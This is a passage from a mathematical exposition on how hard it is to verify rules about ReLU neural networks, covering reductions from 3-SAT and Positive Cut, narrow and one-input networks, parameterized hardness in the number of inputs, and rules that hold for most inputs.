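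The 2023 paper also covers questions about all inputs. It shows that network equivalence is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, and that equivalence and interval properties (rules with plain lists of inequalities) are in many cases the complement of reachability. Wurm published a very short proof in 2026 that equivalence is co-NP-hard, which compares the 3-SAT network with a network that always returns 0. The two are equivalent exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

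In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm added robustness in 2024. The paper connects five problems by reductions, each problem being at most as hard as the next:

$$\text{global robustness}\;\to\;\text{equivalence}\;\to\;\text{robustness of a class}\;\to\;\text{robustness of the output}\;\to\;\text{interval properties}.$$

The last two robustness problems concern a single data point. Global robustness is co-NP-hard, by a reduction from 3-SAT, and interval properties are in co-NP. The problems between them must then also be co-NP-hard and in co-NP, so all five problems are co-NP-complete.

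The paper adds a sixth problem, Lipschitz robustness at a point $\bar x$, which requires that the output change by at most $L$ times the distance from $\bar x$. Its hardness proof contains an error. The proof uses a network that adds up its clause nodes, and assumes that the output grows linearly from the centre of the cube to the boundary. But a clause node with three true literals reaches 1 a third of the way to the boundary and then stays there. For the unsatisfiable formula made of all eight clauses on three variables, the proof sets $L=15$, and the network should be robust at the centre. However, moving every input from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output from 0 to 2.4, more than the 1.5 that $L$ allows. Wurm's 2025 network repairs the proof with $L=1$, because its output is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and otherwise rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of ½.

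### What the 2025 theorem adds

Wurm reported in 2025 knowing of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. Much of the theorem follows quickly from earlier work, but the 2025 paper doesn't cite *Reluplex* or Wurm's own papers from 2023 and 2024, so the theorem looks more isolated than it is.

A construction by Sälzer and Lange from 2021 already implied that propositional rules are hard to check. Their network has a single output $y$, which reaches $n/2$ on the unit cube exactly when a formula with $n$ variables is satisfiable, so the rule "on the unit cube, $y$ is below $n/2$" is co-NP-hard to check. Like Wurm's rule, it consists of a box and a bound. Oblique rules include propositional ones, so they are also co-NP-hard to check.

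Membership in co-NP follows from an even older result, Sontag's theorem of 1985. Sontag proved that deciding sentences of the form "for all real numbers, …" in the logic of linear inequalities is in co-NP, whatever Boolean combination of inequalities follows the "for all". In 2026, Wurm observed that a short formula in this logic can describe a whole ReLU network, so a rule about the network becomes a sentence of this form. Wurm remarks that the certificate arguments in the verification literature are the simplest case of Sontag's theorem.

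Even total monotonicity is closely related to a known problem, checking whether two networks are equivalent. When the matrix $A=0$, the rule is that the network is constant. We can check this by computing the output at one input and testing whether the network is equivalent to one that always returns that value. Conversely, two networks are equivalent exactly when the difference of their outputs is constant and equals 0 at one input. The hardness of equivalence therefore carries over to total monotonicity.

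Most of what the 2025 paper adds concerns the rules themselves. It gives exact definitions of four kinds of rule that researchers had extracted for decades, shows how to translate one kind into another, and allows monotonicity in any order that a matrix can describe. It also covers whether a set of rules contradicts itself and whether it determines a network completely. Neither is a reachability problem about a given network. Wurm later wrote that the interesting differences between the kinds of rule appear in those two questions, since checking a rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for every kind.

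### Short refutations, long proofs

NP and co-NP differ in which answer has a short certificate. A false rule always has a short refutation, but there is good reason to think that some true rules have no short proof.

Suppose there were a proof system in which every true rule has a proof of polynomial length, no false rule has a proof, and a computer can check any proof in polynomial time. Rule checking would then be in NP. Every problem in co-NP reduces to rule checking, so all of co-NP would be in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" answers shows that all of NP would also be in co-NP, so the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

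The belief that NP ≠ co-NP is stronger than the belief that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then NP = co-NP, because an algorithm that decides a problem in polynomial time also decides its complement. Nobody has ruled out that P ≠ NP while NP = co-NP. In that case, every true rule would have a short proof, but no polynomial-time algorithm could find a proof for every true rule.

On a single activation pattern, true rules do have short proofs. Take the rule "on the unit square, $N$ is at most 1" and the pattern on which $N=x_1-x_2$. A counterexample would need $x_1-x_2>1$. Adding the inequalities $x_1\le 1$ and $-x_2\le 0$ gives $x_1-x_2\le 1$, so no counterexample exists. By Farkas' lemma, whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of the inequalities is a contradiction. The weights have polynomial length, so anyone can check the contradiction quickly.

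The 3-SAT network has at least $2^n$ patterns, so a proof that treats each one separately is exponentially long. A proof can sometimes be shorter by covering many patterns at once. For example, if a formula has a thousand variables and its clauses include $(x\lor x\lor x)$ and $(\lnot x\lor\lnot x\lor\lnot x)$, these two clauses force the output to be 0 everywhere, so the proof can ignore the other 999 variables. But unless NP equals co-NP, no proof system has short proofs for every true rule.

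### Is one of the two problems harder?

Proving rules is no harder than finding violations for algorithms that always give the right answer. Such an algorithm for reachability also checks rules if we reverse its final answer, and it takes the same time, so either both problems are in P or neither is.

A short refutation may also be hard to find. If a formula is satisfiable, the rule about its 3-SAT network is false, and any counterexample rounds to a satisfying assignment, so finding a counterexample is as hard as solving the formula. False rules are easier in practice because a lucky guess can end the search early, whereas a search that finds no counterexample has to rule out every case.

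Reductions also don't rank one problem above the other. An ordinary reduction must preserve the answer, so if reachability had such a reduction to rule checking, reachability would be in co-NP, and NP would equal co-NP. The same holds in the other direction. So if the two classes differ, neither problem reduces to the other, and they are incomparable in this sense.

### Global rules and local robustness

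Checking a global rule and checking local robustness are both co-NP-complete. A global rule may cover the whole input space, while local robustness concerns a tiny box around one data point, but the larger region does not put the problem in a higher complexity class.

Wurm's 2024 chain of reductions only partly explains this, because its step from equivalence to robustness of a class at a data point sets the radius $\varepsilon$ to infinity, which makes the "neighbourhood" the entire input space. The 3-SAT network shows that a finite radius is also enough. The unit cube is the set of inputs whose coordinates all lie within ½ of those of the centre $(½,\dots,½)$. If the network also has a second output that is always ½, it assigns the centre to the second class. This classification is robust within distance ½ exactly when the network assigns the whole cube to the second class, that is, when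 the formula is unsatisfiable. The rule about the unit cube is therefore a local robustness property.

The neighbourhood can be as small as one likes. Replace the literal nodes by

$$v_i=f(100x_i-50),\qquad \bar v_i=f(50-100x_i).$$

As $x_i$ goes from 0.49 to 0.51, these nodes take all the values they used to take as $x_i$ went from 0 to 1, so robustness within distance 0.01 of the centre is as hard to check as the original rule. A radius of $\varepsilon$ needs weights of about $1/\varepsilon$, which take only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits each to write.

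A larger region doesn't make refutations longer, because their length depends only on the number of nodes and inequalities.

Checking a particular network can still be much easier over a small region. Within 0.1 of $(0.9,\,0.1)$, the first input of the distance network is always at least 0.8 and the second at most 0.2. Only one activation pattern is possible, so a single linear program can check any bound on the output. Complexity classes don't reflect such differences because they describe the hardest instances.

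A useful global rule also differs from local robustness at every point, because it needs a condition that leaves out the inputs where a change of class is acceptable. Wurm remarks that a network with more than one class can hardly ever be robust at every point. Near a boundary between two classes, a small change of input normally changes the class. To avoid this, the network would need a strip between the two regions where both classes tie, and ordinary training does not produce such strips.

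The complexity class does rise when a question mixes "there is" with "for all". A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, that forces a network to predict a certain class whatever the rest of the image shows. Detecting one means deciding whether *there is* a patch such that *all* images carrying it get that class. Wurm proved in 2026 that this is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for ReLU networks if the pixels of the patch come from a finite list of values. For any one patch, the question is an ordinary rule, so the added complexity comes from the search over patches. Polynomially many calls to a rule checker cannot replace that search unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes above NP, collapses.

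## Which restrictions on the network make checking easy?

Checking becomes easy when the depth and the number of inputs are both fixed. Apart from a few extreme cases, limiting only the depth, the width (the number of nodes in the largest hidden layer) or the number of inputs isn't enough. For example, Wurm's 3-SAT network has only four hidden layers, but its width and number of inputs grow with the formula.

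| Restriction on the network | Complexity of checking |
|---|---|
| No hidden layers | in P |
| One hidden layer and one output | co-NP-complete |
| One node in each hidden layer | in P |
| Two nodes in each hidden layer | open |
| Four nodes in each hidden layer | co-NP-complete |
| One input | co-NP-complete |
| Number of hidden layers and number of inputs both fixed | in P |

Each row covers rules that amount to a single reachability problem whose constraints are plain lists of inequalities, so the rule itself adds no difficulty.

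### One hidden layer

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that the rule "the output is never positive" is co-NP-complete to check for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their paper, *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, was later retitled *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*. The proof starts from a graph problem called Positive Cut. Each edge has an integer weight, and some weights are negative. A cut splits the nodes into two groups, and its weight is the sum of the weights of all edges between the groups. The problem is to decide whether any cut has positive weight.

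Take three nodes, with weight 2 on the edge between 1 and 2, weight −1 between 2 and 3, and weight −3 between 1 and 3. There are three cuts:

| Cut | Weight |
|---|---|
| Node 1 against nodes 2 and 3 | $2-3=-1$ |
| Node 2 against nodes 1 and 3 | $2-1=1$ |
| Node 3 against nodes 1 and 2 | $-1-3=-4$ |

The answer is "yes", because separating node 2 from the others gives a cut of weight 1. This is easy to see with three nodes, but a graph with 100 nodes has $2^{99}-1$ cuts.

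The network has one input per graph node and adds up a weighted distance for each edge:

$$N(x)=2\,|x_1-x_2|-|x_2-x_3|-3\,|x_1-x_3|.$$

Each distance takes two ReLU nodes, so this network has six hidden nodes in a single layer. To turn a cut into an input, we set the coordinates in one group to 1 and those in the other to 0. An edge between the groups then contributes its weight, and every other edge contributes 0. The cut around node 2 becomes $(0,1,0)$, where the output is $2-1-0=1$. A positive cut therefore gives a counterexample to the rule.

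It remains to show that fractional inputs can't produce a positive output when no cut is positive. The 3-SAT reductions needed special gadgets for this, but here it follows from the formula. At $(0.2,\,0.9,\,0.5)$ the output is $2(0.7)-0.4-3(0.3)=0.1$. Imagine a threshold that moves up from 0.2 to 0.9 and separates the coordinates below it from those above it. Between 0.2 and 0.5 it separates node 1 from the other two, which is the cut of weight −1. Between 0.5 and 0.9 it separates node 2 from the other two, which is the cut of weight 1. The distance $|x_i-x_j|$ is the length of the stretch on which the threshold lies between $x_i$ and $x_j$, so

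$$N(0.2,\,0.9,\,0.5)=0.3\cdot(-1)+0.4\cdot 1=0.1.$$

In general, the output at any input is a sum of cut weights, each multiplied by a length, so if no cut has positive weight, no output is positive. For example, changing the weight between nodes 2 and 3 from −1 to −2 lowers the weights of the three cuts to −1, 0 and −5, so no output is positive.

Positive Cut would be trivial if all weights were positive, since every cut would then be positive too. The mixture of signs makes it hard. Froese and colleagues prove this by a reduction from Densest Cut, which asks whether some cut contains more than a fraction $a/b$ of all the edges that could run between its two groups. Give each pair of nodes that an edge joins the weight $b-a$, and every other pair the weight $-a$. (The paper multiplies both by $b$, which makes no difference.) If a cut separates $p$ pairs, of which edges join $e$, its weight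 is

$$(b-a)e-a(p-e)=be-ap,$$

which is positive exactly when $e/p>a/b$.

Restricting the inputs to a small region doesn't make checking easy either. The cut network has no biases, so dividing an input by 100 divides the output by 100. If there is a counterexample anywhere, there is therefore one in every ball around the origin, such as $(0,\,0.01,\,0)$ with output 0.01. Biases in the hidden layer can move the centre from the origin to any other point, and a bias at the output can change the bound from 0 to any number $t$. The rule "on this region, the output is at most $t$" is therefore co-NP-hard to check for every fixed region that contains a ball, however small. Fitting the 3-SAT network into a smaller region requires larger weights, but the cut network's weights stay the same.

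Froese and colleagues (2024) describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, but Sälzer and Lange had effectively settled it for the unit cube in 2021. The literals $x_i$ and $1-x_i$ in their one-output network are linear, so folding them into the weights of the next nodes leaves a single hidden layer. The 2024 result covers every region that contains an open set.

The paper also notes that an earlier theorem by Kulmburg and Althoff about zonotopes implies the hardness. A zonotope is the set of all sums that take one point from each of several line segments. Group the hidden nodes by the sign of their output weight, and scale these weights to 1 and −1:

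$$N(x)=\sum_{i\in I^+}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)-\sum_{i\in I^-}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

The Minkowski sum of the segments from 0 to $w_i$ for $i\in I^+$ is a zonotope, $Z^+$, and the segments for $i\in I^-$ give another, $Z^-$. Each sum of ReLUs equals the largest value of $y\cdot x$ over the points $y$ in its zonotope. So the output is never positive if and only if $Z^+$ lies inside $Z^-$.

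For example, for the network $N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, $Z^+$ is the segment from the origin to $(1,1)$ and $Z^-$ is the unit square. The segment lies inside the square, so the output is never positive. If the first term is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.2x_1+x_2)$ instead, the segment ends at $(1.2,\,1)$, outside the square, and the output at $(1,0)$ is 0.2.

### "Always 0" and "never positive"

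For networks with one hidden layer, changing the rule from "the output is never positive" to "the output is always 0" makes it checkable in polynomial time, even though the new rule looks stricter.

With one hidden layer, each hidden node bends the function along one hyperplane, the set of inputs at which its weighted sum is 0. Several nodes may share a hyperplane, and their bends can cancel, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)=x_1-x_2$. The algorithm groups the nodes by hyperplane and adds up the bends in each group. If the bends in some group don't cancel, the function isn't linear near that hyperplane, so it can't be 0 everywhere. If all bends cancel, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, and the algorithm checks whether the coefficients and the constant are all 0.

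In the cut network, the bend along $x_i=x_j$ is proportional to the weight of the edge between $i$ and $j$, so a single edge with a non-zero weight proves that the output isn't always 0. Whether the output is ever positive depends on how the edge weights combine in a cut, which the bend along a single hyperplane doesn't determine.

With two hidden layers, checking "always 0" becomes hard as well. Feeding the output of the cut network into one more ReLU node gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(N(x))$, which is always 0 exactly when $N(x)$ is never positive. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use this step to extend their hardness results. They also count the output layer, so they place the boundary between two and three layers.

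Two networks are equivalent when their difference is always 0, and the difference of two networks with one hidden layer also has one hidden layer. Equivalence is therefore easy to check for one hidden layer and hard for two. The same is true of the total monotonicity rule with $A=0$, which requires the output to be constant. Froese and colleagues show that convexity is also easy to check for one hidden layer and hard for two. A network with one hidden layer is convex exactly when every leftover bend goes upwards. The cut network for the three-node graph fails this test because two of its edges have negative weights.

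| Question | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output always 0? | in P | co-NP-complete |
| Are two networks equivalent? | in P | co-NP-complete |
| Is the function convex? | in P | co-NP-hard |
| Is the output never positive? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

### Narrow networks

A network with one node in each hidden layer is easy to check, however deep it is. After the first hidden layer, it carries a single number. Each later node multiplies that number by a constant, adds another constant and sets negative results to 0. As the first node's weighted sum increases, the output is therefore constant, then sloped, then constant again, like the clipping function $f$, though some of these pieces may be missing. Because there are never more than three pieces, a checker needs at most three linear programs for each inequality in the conclusion.

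Checking is hard even when a network has only four nodes per layer. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues proved that the reachability problem is NP-complete for networks of width 4 with four inputs, where both the input set and the target set are boxes. Their network has many layers and simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Each copy of a fixed block of layers carries out one step of the machine, so a longer computation needs more layers.

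The tape has to fit into the four numbers that pass from layer to layer. The construction writes each number in base 4 and uses the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The word 101 becomes

$$\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{3}{64}=0.859375.$$

The number lies between ¼ and ½ if the first bit is 0, and between ¾ and 1 if it is 1. The gap between ½ and ¾ allows a continuous function to distinguish the two cases. To get to the next bit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it just read. Here that gives $3.4375-3=0.4375$, which encodes 01.

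One number encodes the Turing machine's tape to the left of the head, a second encodes the tape to the right along with the machine's internal state, and a third serves as scratch space. Every problem in NP has a machine that checks certificates in polynomial time, so one can leave the certificate as a free part of the input and ask whether some choice of it makes the machine accept.

A box of inputs also contains numbers that encode no tape at all, such as 0.6. No ReLU network can convert every number in the box into a valid code in any useful way. The valid codes form a set full of gaps, and a continuous function from a box into such a set must be constant. The fourth number therefore serves as an error flag. Before reading a digit of a number $x$, the network computes $\mathrm{err}(4x)$, where

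$$\mathrm{err}(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(3-z-\mathrm{ReLU}(5-2z-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-z+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)))\big).$$

For $z$ between 0 and 4, this is 0 if $z$ lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive otherwise. At $x=0.6$ it gives $\mathrm{err}(2.4)=0.4$. The flag stores the largest error so far, so once it is positive it can't return to 0. In the target set, the machine is in its accepting state and the flag is 0. Digits that the machine never reads may be invalid, but they don't affect the computation.

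The corresponding rule is "for every input in the box, the machine has not accepted or the flag is positive", and checking it is co-NP-complete. For width 3, Bournez and colleagues cite a hardness result from their companion paper, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, apparently with inputs restricted to valid codes. They leave the width-2 case open.

The problem gets harder still if the network's description contains the block only once, along with the number of times to repeat it. If that number is written in binary, the block can repeat exponentially many times in the number of digits, and reachability becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can solve the problem, since such an algorithm could decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever halts. Both results hold at width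 4.

### A single input

The width-4 network has four inputs, but checking is hard even with one input if the depth can grow. Froese and colleagues proved in 2026 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one input ever has a positive output. A single real number can encode a list of choices in its digits, and a deep network can extract the choices one by one.

They start from formulas without negations, such as

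$$(z_2\lor z_5)\land(z_4\lor z_9)\land(z_7\lor z_8),$$

and ask whether setting exactly $k$ variables to true can satisfy the formula. This is NP-hard when $k$ is part of the instance. With ten variables, $z_0$ to $z_9$, and $k=3$, a three-digit number can name the three variables. The input 274 stands for $z_2$, $z_7$ and $z_4$, which satisfy the example.

To read the hundreds digit, the first hidden layer computes an approximate step at each multiple of 100 up to 900:

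$$\sigma_a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(x-a+½)\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(x-a)\big).$$

This step is 0 up to $a-½$ and 1 from $a$ onwards. For the input 274, the steps at 100 and 200 are 1 and the others are 0, so their sum is 2, the first digit. The network then subtracts 200, and the next layer extracts the 7 from the remaining 74 in the same way. In general, $k$ hidden layers extract $k$ digits, and a few more layers evaluate the formula.

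As in the 3-SAT network, inputs between the intended ones could cause problems. At 199.7, for example, the step at 200 is only partly complete, and the "hundreds digit" comes out as 1.4. For each digit position and each variable $z_i$, the layers that evaluate the formula therefore compute a narrow spike that is positive only if the digit is within 1/8 of $i$. The value 1.4 is too far from every whole number, so it sets no variable to true. Since the formula has no negations, setting fewer variables to true can't help satisfy it. The output is therefore positive for some input only if some choice of $k$ variables satisfies the formula.

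### Fixing the depth and the number of inputs

With few inputs, most of a network's conceivable activation patterns never occur. Suppose that a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 nodes. Each node contributes one line in the plane, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most

$$1+100+\binom{100}{2}=5051$$

pieces, whereas there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, conceivable patterns. In general, $n$ hyperplanes cut $d$-dimensional space into at most $\binom n0+\binom n1+\dots+\binom nd$ pieces, which for fixed $d$ grows like $n^d$.

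Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the linear regions one hidden layer at a time:

1. Start with the whole input space as one region.
2. On each region found so far, the weighted sums of the next hidden layer are linear functions plus constants. Draw the hyperplanes on which these sums are 0, and cut the region along them.
3. Use a linear program to discard every piece that is flat, such as a piece of a line in the plane. Store each remaining piece as a list of inequalities, together with the linear formula that the network computes on it.
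4. After the last hidden layer, run one linear program for each region and each inequality in the rule's conclusion, to find out whether any input in the region that meets the condition breaks that inequality.

Discarding flat pieces loses nothing, because the stored regions include their boundaries and together they cover the whole space.

A small example is the distance network with a second hidden layer added, so that it computes $M(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(|x_1-x_2|-½)$. The rule to check is "on the unit square, $M$ is at most ½". Both nodes in the first hidden layer switch on or off at the line $x_1=x_2$, which cuts the plane into two regions. In the region with $x_1\ge x_2$, the second layer receives $x_1-x_2-½$, so the line $x_1-x_2=½$ cuts this region in two. The line $x_2-x_1=½$ cuts the other region in the same way.

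| Region | $M$ | Largest value in the unit square |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1-x_2\ge ½$ | $x_1-x_2-½$ | ½, at $(1,0)$ |
| $0\le x_1-x_2\le ½$ | 0 | 0 |
| $0\le x_2-x_1\le ½$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2-x_1\ge ½$ | $x_2-x_1-½$ | ½, at $(0,1)$ |

The rule applies, and it took four linear programs to show this, although three ReLU nodes have eight conceivable patterns.

Each hidden layer multiplies the number of regions by at most about $n^d$, where $n$ is the width. With $h$ hidden layers, the whole algorithm takes

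$$n^{hd}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(N)$$

steps, where $N$ is the length of the input data and $\mathrm{poly}(N)$ is some polynomial in it. If $h$ and $d$ are fixed, this is a polynomial. If either of them can grow, it isn't, which fits the hardness results for one hidden layer and for one input.

The polynomial can still be very large. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 nodes, there are at most $5051^2$ regions, or about 25 million. With 20 inputs and only one hidden layer of 100 nodes, the bound is about $7\times10^{20}$.

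Froese and colleagues state the result for plain lists of inequalities, but the same idea covers every kind of rule in Wurm's theorem. If a rule contains $m$ inequalities, the checker can also cut the regions along their hyperplanes, this time keeping the flat pieces in case the rule contains a condition such as $x_1=0$. Each inequality is then either true or false throughout each piece, so the checker can evaluate any Boolean combination or count of them. For fixed $h$ and $d$, the number of pieces is still polynomial. A long "and" of "or"s can make a rule hard to check even for a constant network, but only when $d$ is large. Monotonicity rules compare two input vectors, so they double $d$.

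### Can the number of inputs leave the exponent?

If the number of inputs $d$ is fixed, then $n^{hd}$ is a polynomial, but its degree grows with $d$. A better algorithm might take $2^d\cdot N$ steps, so that adding inputs would increase only the constant factor. For $N=1000$ and $d=5$, $2^d\cdot N$ is 32,000, while $N^d$ is $10^{15}$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ if some algorithm solves it in $g(d)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(N)$ steps, where $g$ can be any function but the polynomial must not depend on $d$.

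Most researchers believe that some problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm. The standard example is Clique, which asks whether a graph contains $k$ nodes that are all joined to one another. In a graph with $n$ nodes, trying every set of $k$ nodes takes about $n^k$ steps. Clique is complete for a class called W[1], the first in a series W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, each containing the one before. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1], including Clique.

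Froese and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding a positive output is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. The reductions from 3-SAT and Positive Cut don't prove this, because they use one input for every variable or graph node. The new reduction fits a large graph into a network with about $k$ inputs.

It starts from a version of Clique in which every node has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Each colour gets one input, and the value of that input names a node. Suppose that there are two red nodes, numbered 1 and 2, and two blue nodes, numbered 4 and 8, and that the only edge joins 1 and 8. The hidden layer computes two kinds of spike:

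- For each colour, a function of that colour's input rises to 1 at the number of each node with that colour and is 0 at distance 1/8 or more from all of them.
- For each pair of colours, a function of the *sum* of their two inputs rises to 1 at the sum for each edge and is 0 at distance ¼ or more from all such sums.

At $(1,8)$ both node spikes are 1. The edge spike is also 1, because $1+8=9$ is the sum for the edge, so the output is 3. At $(2,8)$ the sum is 10, which is not the sum for any edge, so the output is 2.

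The reduction numbers the nodes using a Sidon set, a set of numbers in which all sums of two members are different. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. If the red nodes were instead numbered 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 3 and 4, then $1+4$ and $2+3$ would both be 5, and the network could not distinguish the two pairs. Larger Sidon sets exist whose members grow only polynomially, so the weights stay short.

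With $k$ colours there are $k$ node functions and $k(k-1)/2$ edge functions. Their total reaches $T=k+k(k-1)/2$ if the graph contains the required clique. Otherwise, at every input at least one function is 0, and the total never exceeds $T-1$. After subtracting $T-1$, the output is positive at some input exactly when the graph contains the clique. So an algorithm that kept the number of inputs out of the exponent of its running time would do the same for the size of the clique.

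Extra depth makes the problem harder in this sense too. Froese and colleagues prove that it is W[$h$]-hard for $h$ hidden layers. They also prove that, even with a single input, the problem parameterized by depth is hard for W[1], W[2] and every later level, so the exponent of the running time is expected to depend on the depth too.

For some other questions about ReLU networks, the number of inputs $d$ doesn't have to appear in the exponent of the network's size. A ReLU layer is injective if different inputs always produce different lists of node values. The 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues proves that checking this is co-NP-complete, but gives an algorithm that takes $(d+1)^d\cdot\mathrm{poly}(N)$ steps. For 1,000 nodes and five inputs, $(d+1)^d$ is only 7,776, while listing the regions would involve a factor of about $1000^5=10^{15}$. The algorithm searches for a region on which the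 active nodes don't determine the input. At each stage it finds at most $d+1$ nodes, at least one of which must be active at any point still under consideration, so it only has to try those nodes instead of all 1,000. With a second hidden layer, checking injectivity becomes W[1]-hard as well.

### The lower bounds that lost their support

In September 2026, Froese and colleagues concluded that listing all regions is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They needed this assumption because W[1]-hardness alone doesn't rule out an algorithm with a much smaller exponent, such as one that runs in time $N^{\sqrt d}$. An algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $d$ would give a similarly fast algorithm for Clique, and through it a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm for 3-SAT, which would contradict the hypothesis.

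The AI-generated algorithms of October 2026 solve 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so this is no longer a contradiction. Several lower bounds have lost their support:

- For a fixed number of hidden layers, no algorithm finds a positive output in $g(d)\cdot N^{o(d)}$ steps.
- For a single input, no algorithm does so in $g(h)\cdot N^{o(h)}$ steps.
- If both can vary, no algorithm does so in $g(h,d)\cdot N^{o((h+d)^2)}$ steps.
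- No algorithm checks whether a ReLU layer with $m$ nodes is injective in $2^{o(m+d)}$ steps. This bound comes from the 2024 paper.

The same applies to the matching bounds for "the output is always 0" with two hidden layers. The refutation removes the argument for these statements but doesn't show that any of them is false.

The NP-hardness and W-hardness results would hold even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false, because their reductions don't use it. A polynomial-time checker for networks with one hidden layer would still imply P = NP, and a fixed-parameter algorithm would imply that every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. The hypothesis implies that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable, so refuting it would remove one reason to believe this. But a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm for 3-SAT is not known to yield a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique.

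The refutation doesn't provide a faster checker either. A fast checker would give a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but the converse is much less useful. Reachability is in NP, so one can translate any reachability problem into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has to describe all the weights and the arithmetic with them. Its number of variables grows with $N$, and a running time of $2^{o(N)}$ can be far worse than $n^{hd}$, which is polynomial for fixed $h$ and $d$. Wurm's 3-SAT networks are an exception, because one can read the formula off the weights and pass it to the new algorithm, but a trained network doesn't normally contain such a formula.

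Even under the hypothesis, "essentially the best possible" did not rule out a smaller exponent, such as $d/2$ instead of $d$. Froese and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could achieve $n^{cd}$ for some $c<1$.

### Restrictions on the weights

Restricting a network to small or sparse weights doesn't make checking easy. In the cut network, each hidden node has only two incoming connections, with weights 1 and −1. In the Clique reduction, each hidden node has at most two incoming connections, and its weights and bias grow only polynomially with the size of the graph.

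The signs of the weights matter more. A network is input-convex if every weight after the first hidden layer, including those to the output, is at least 0. Biases and the weights from the inputs may be negative. Such a network computes a convex function. Froese and colleagues suggest that this design could avoid some of the hardness.

How much this helps depends on whether the rule bounds the output from below or above. A single linear program can check a lower bound such as "on the unit cube, the output is at least $t$". It replaces each equation $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ with the inequalities $y\ge s$ and $y\ge 0$, and minimises the output. Larger node values can never lower the output, so the program's minimum equals the network's true minimum.

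Checking an upper bound on the output over the unit cube remains hard for input-convex networks. If all edge weights in the cut network are 1, the network is input-convex, and its largest output on the cube is the largest number of edges in any cut. For a triangle, this is 2, reached for example at $(0,1,0)$. Finding the largest cut of a general graph is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard.

### Smooth activations

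If the hidden nodes apply a smooth function such as the sigmoid or tanh instead of ReLU, it is unknown whether any algorithm can check all rules exactly. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that computing the extreme outputs up to an error $\varepsilon$ is NP-complete for a broad class of activations that includes the sigmoid. Restricting the width doesn't make approximate checking easy either. Bournez and colleagues consider a checker that must answer "yes" if some output comes within $\delta$ of the target set and "no" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away, and may give either answer in between. They prove that this task is NP-complete at width 6 for the sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations. Four of the six nodes carry the numbers from the ReLU construction, and the other two approximate ReLU closely enough to keep the error within the tolerance.

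## What if a rule only has to hold for most inputs?

Few networks in use have both few inputs and few layers, so another way to make checking easier is to ask less of the rule. A bank might accept a rule about its scoring network that fails for one applicant in a million. There are then three different questions to ask about the region of inputs that meet the rule's condition:

- Does the rule hold everywhere in the region?
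- On exactly what fraction of the region does it hold?
- Is that fraction probably above some threshold, such as 99.9%?

Wurm's theorem is about deciding whether a rule holds for every input, which is co-NP-complete. Computing the exact fraction of inputs for which it holds is at least as hard and probably much harder. But testing a few thousand random inputs is often enough to show that this fraction is probably above a given threshold, however large the network is. A rule that passes such a test by a wide margin can still fail for some inputs.

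### How small the failing region can be

Eight different clauses contain each of the variables $a$, $b$ and $c$ once, with or without "not", and each clause rules out exactly one assignment. Take all of them except $(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor\lnot c)$. Only "true, true, true" satisfies the other seven, and on the unit cube their 3-SAT network simplifies to

$$N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-2\,[(1-x_1)+(1-x_2)+(1-x_3)]\big).$$

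The output is 1 at the corner $(1,1,1)$ and falls to 0 a short way from it. Any of three rules about this network would reveal that the formula is satisfiable, but they fail on very different shares of the cube:

| Rule on the unit cube | Where it fails | Share of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ is below 1 | at $(1,1,1)$ only | 0 |
| $N$ is at most ½ | where $(1-x_1)+(1-x_2)+(1-x_3)<¼$ | 1/384 |
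| $N$ is never positive | where the same sum is below ½ | 1/48 |

The rule "$N$ is below 1" is false, but it holds on 100% of the volume. The same happens for any formula that has exactly one satisfying assignment and three different variables in each clause. Changing any one variable in that assignment makes some clause false, so that variable supplies the clause's only true literal. Near the satisfying corner, the clause's other two literal nodes are 0, so the clause node can reach 1 only if the variable's input is exactly 0 or 1. This applies to every variable, so the output is 1 only at a single point.

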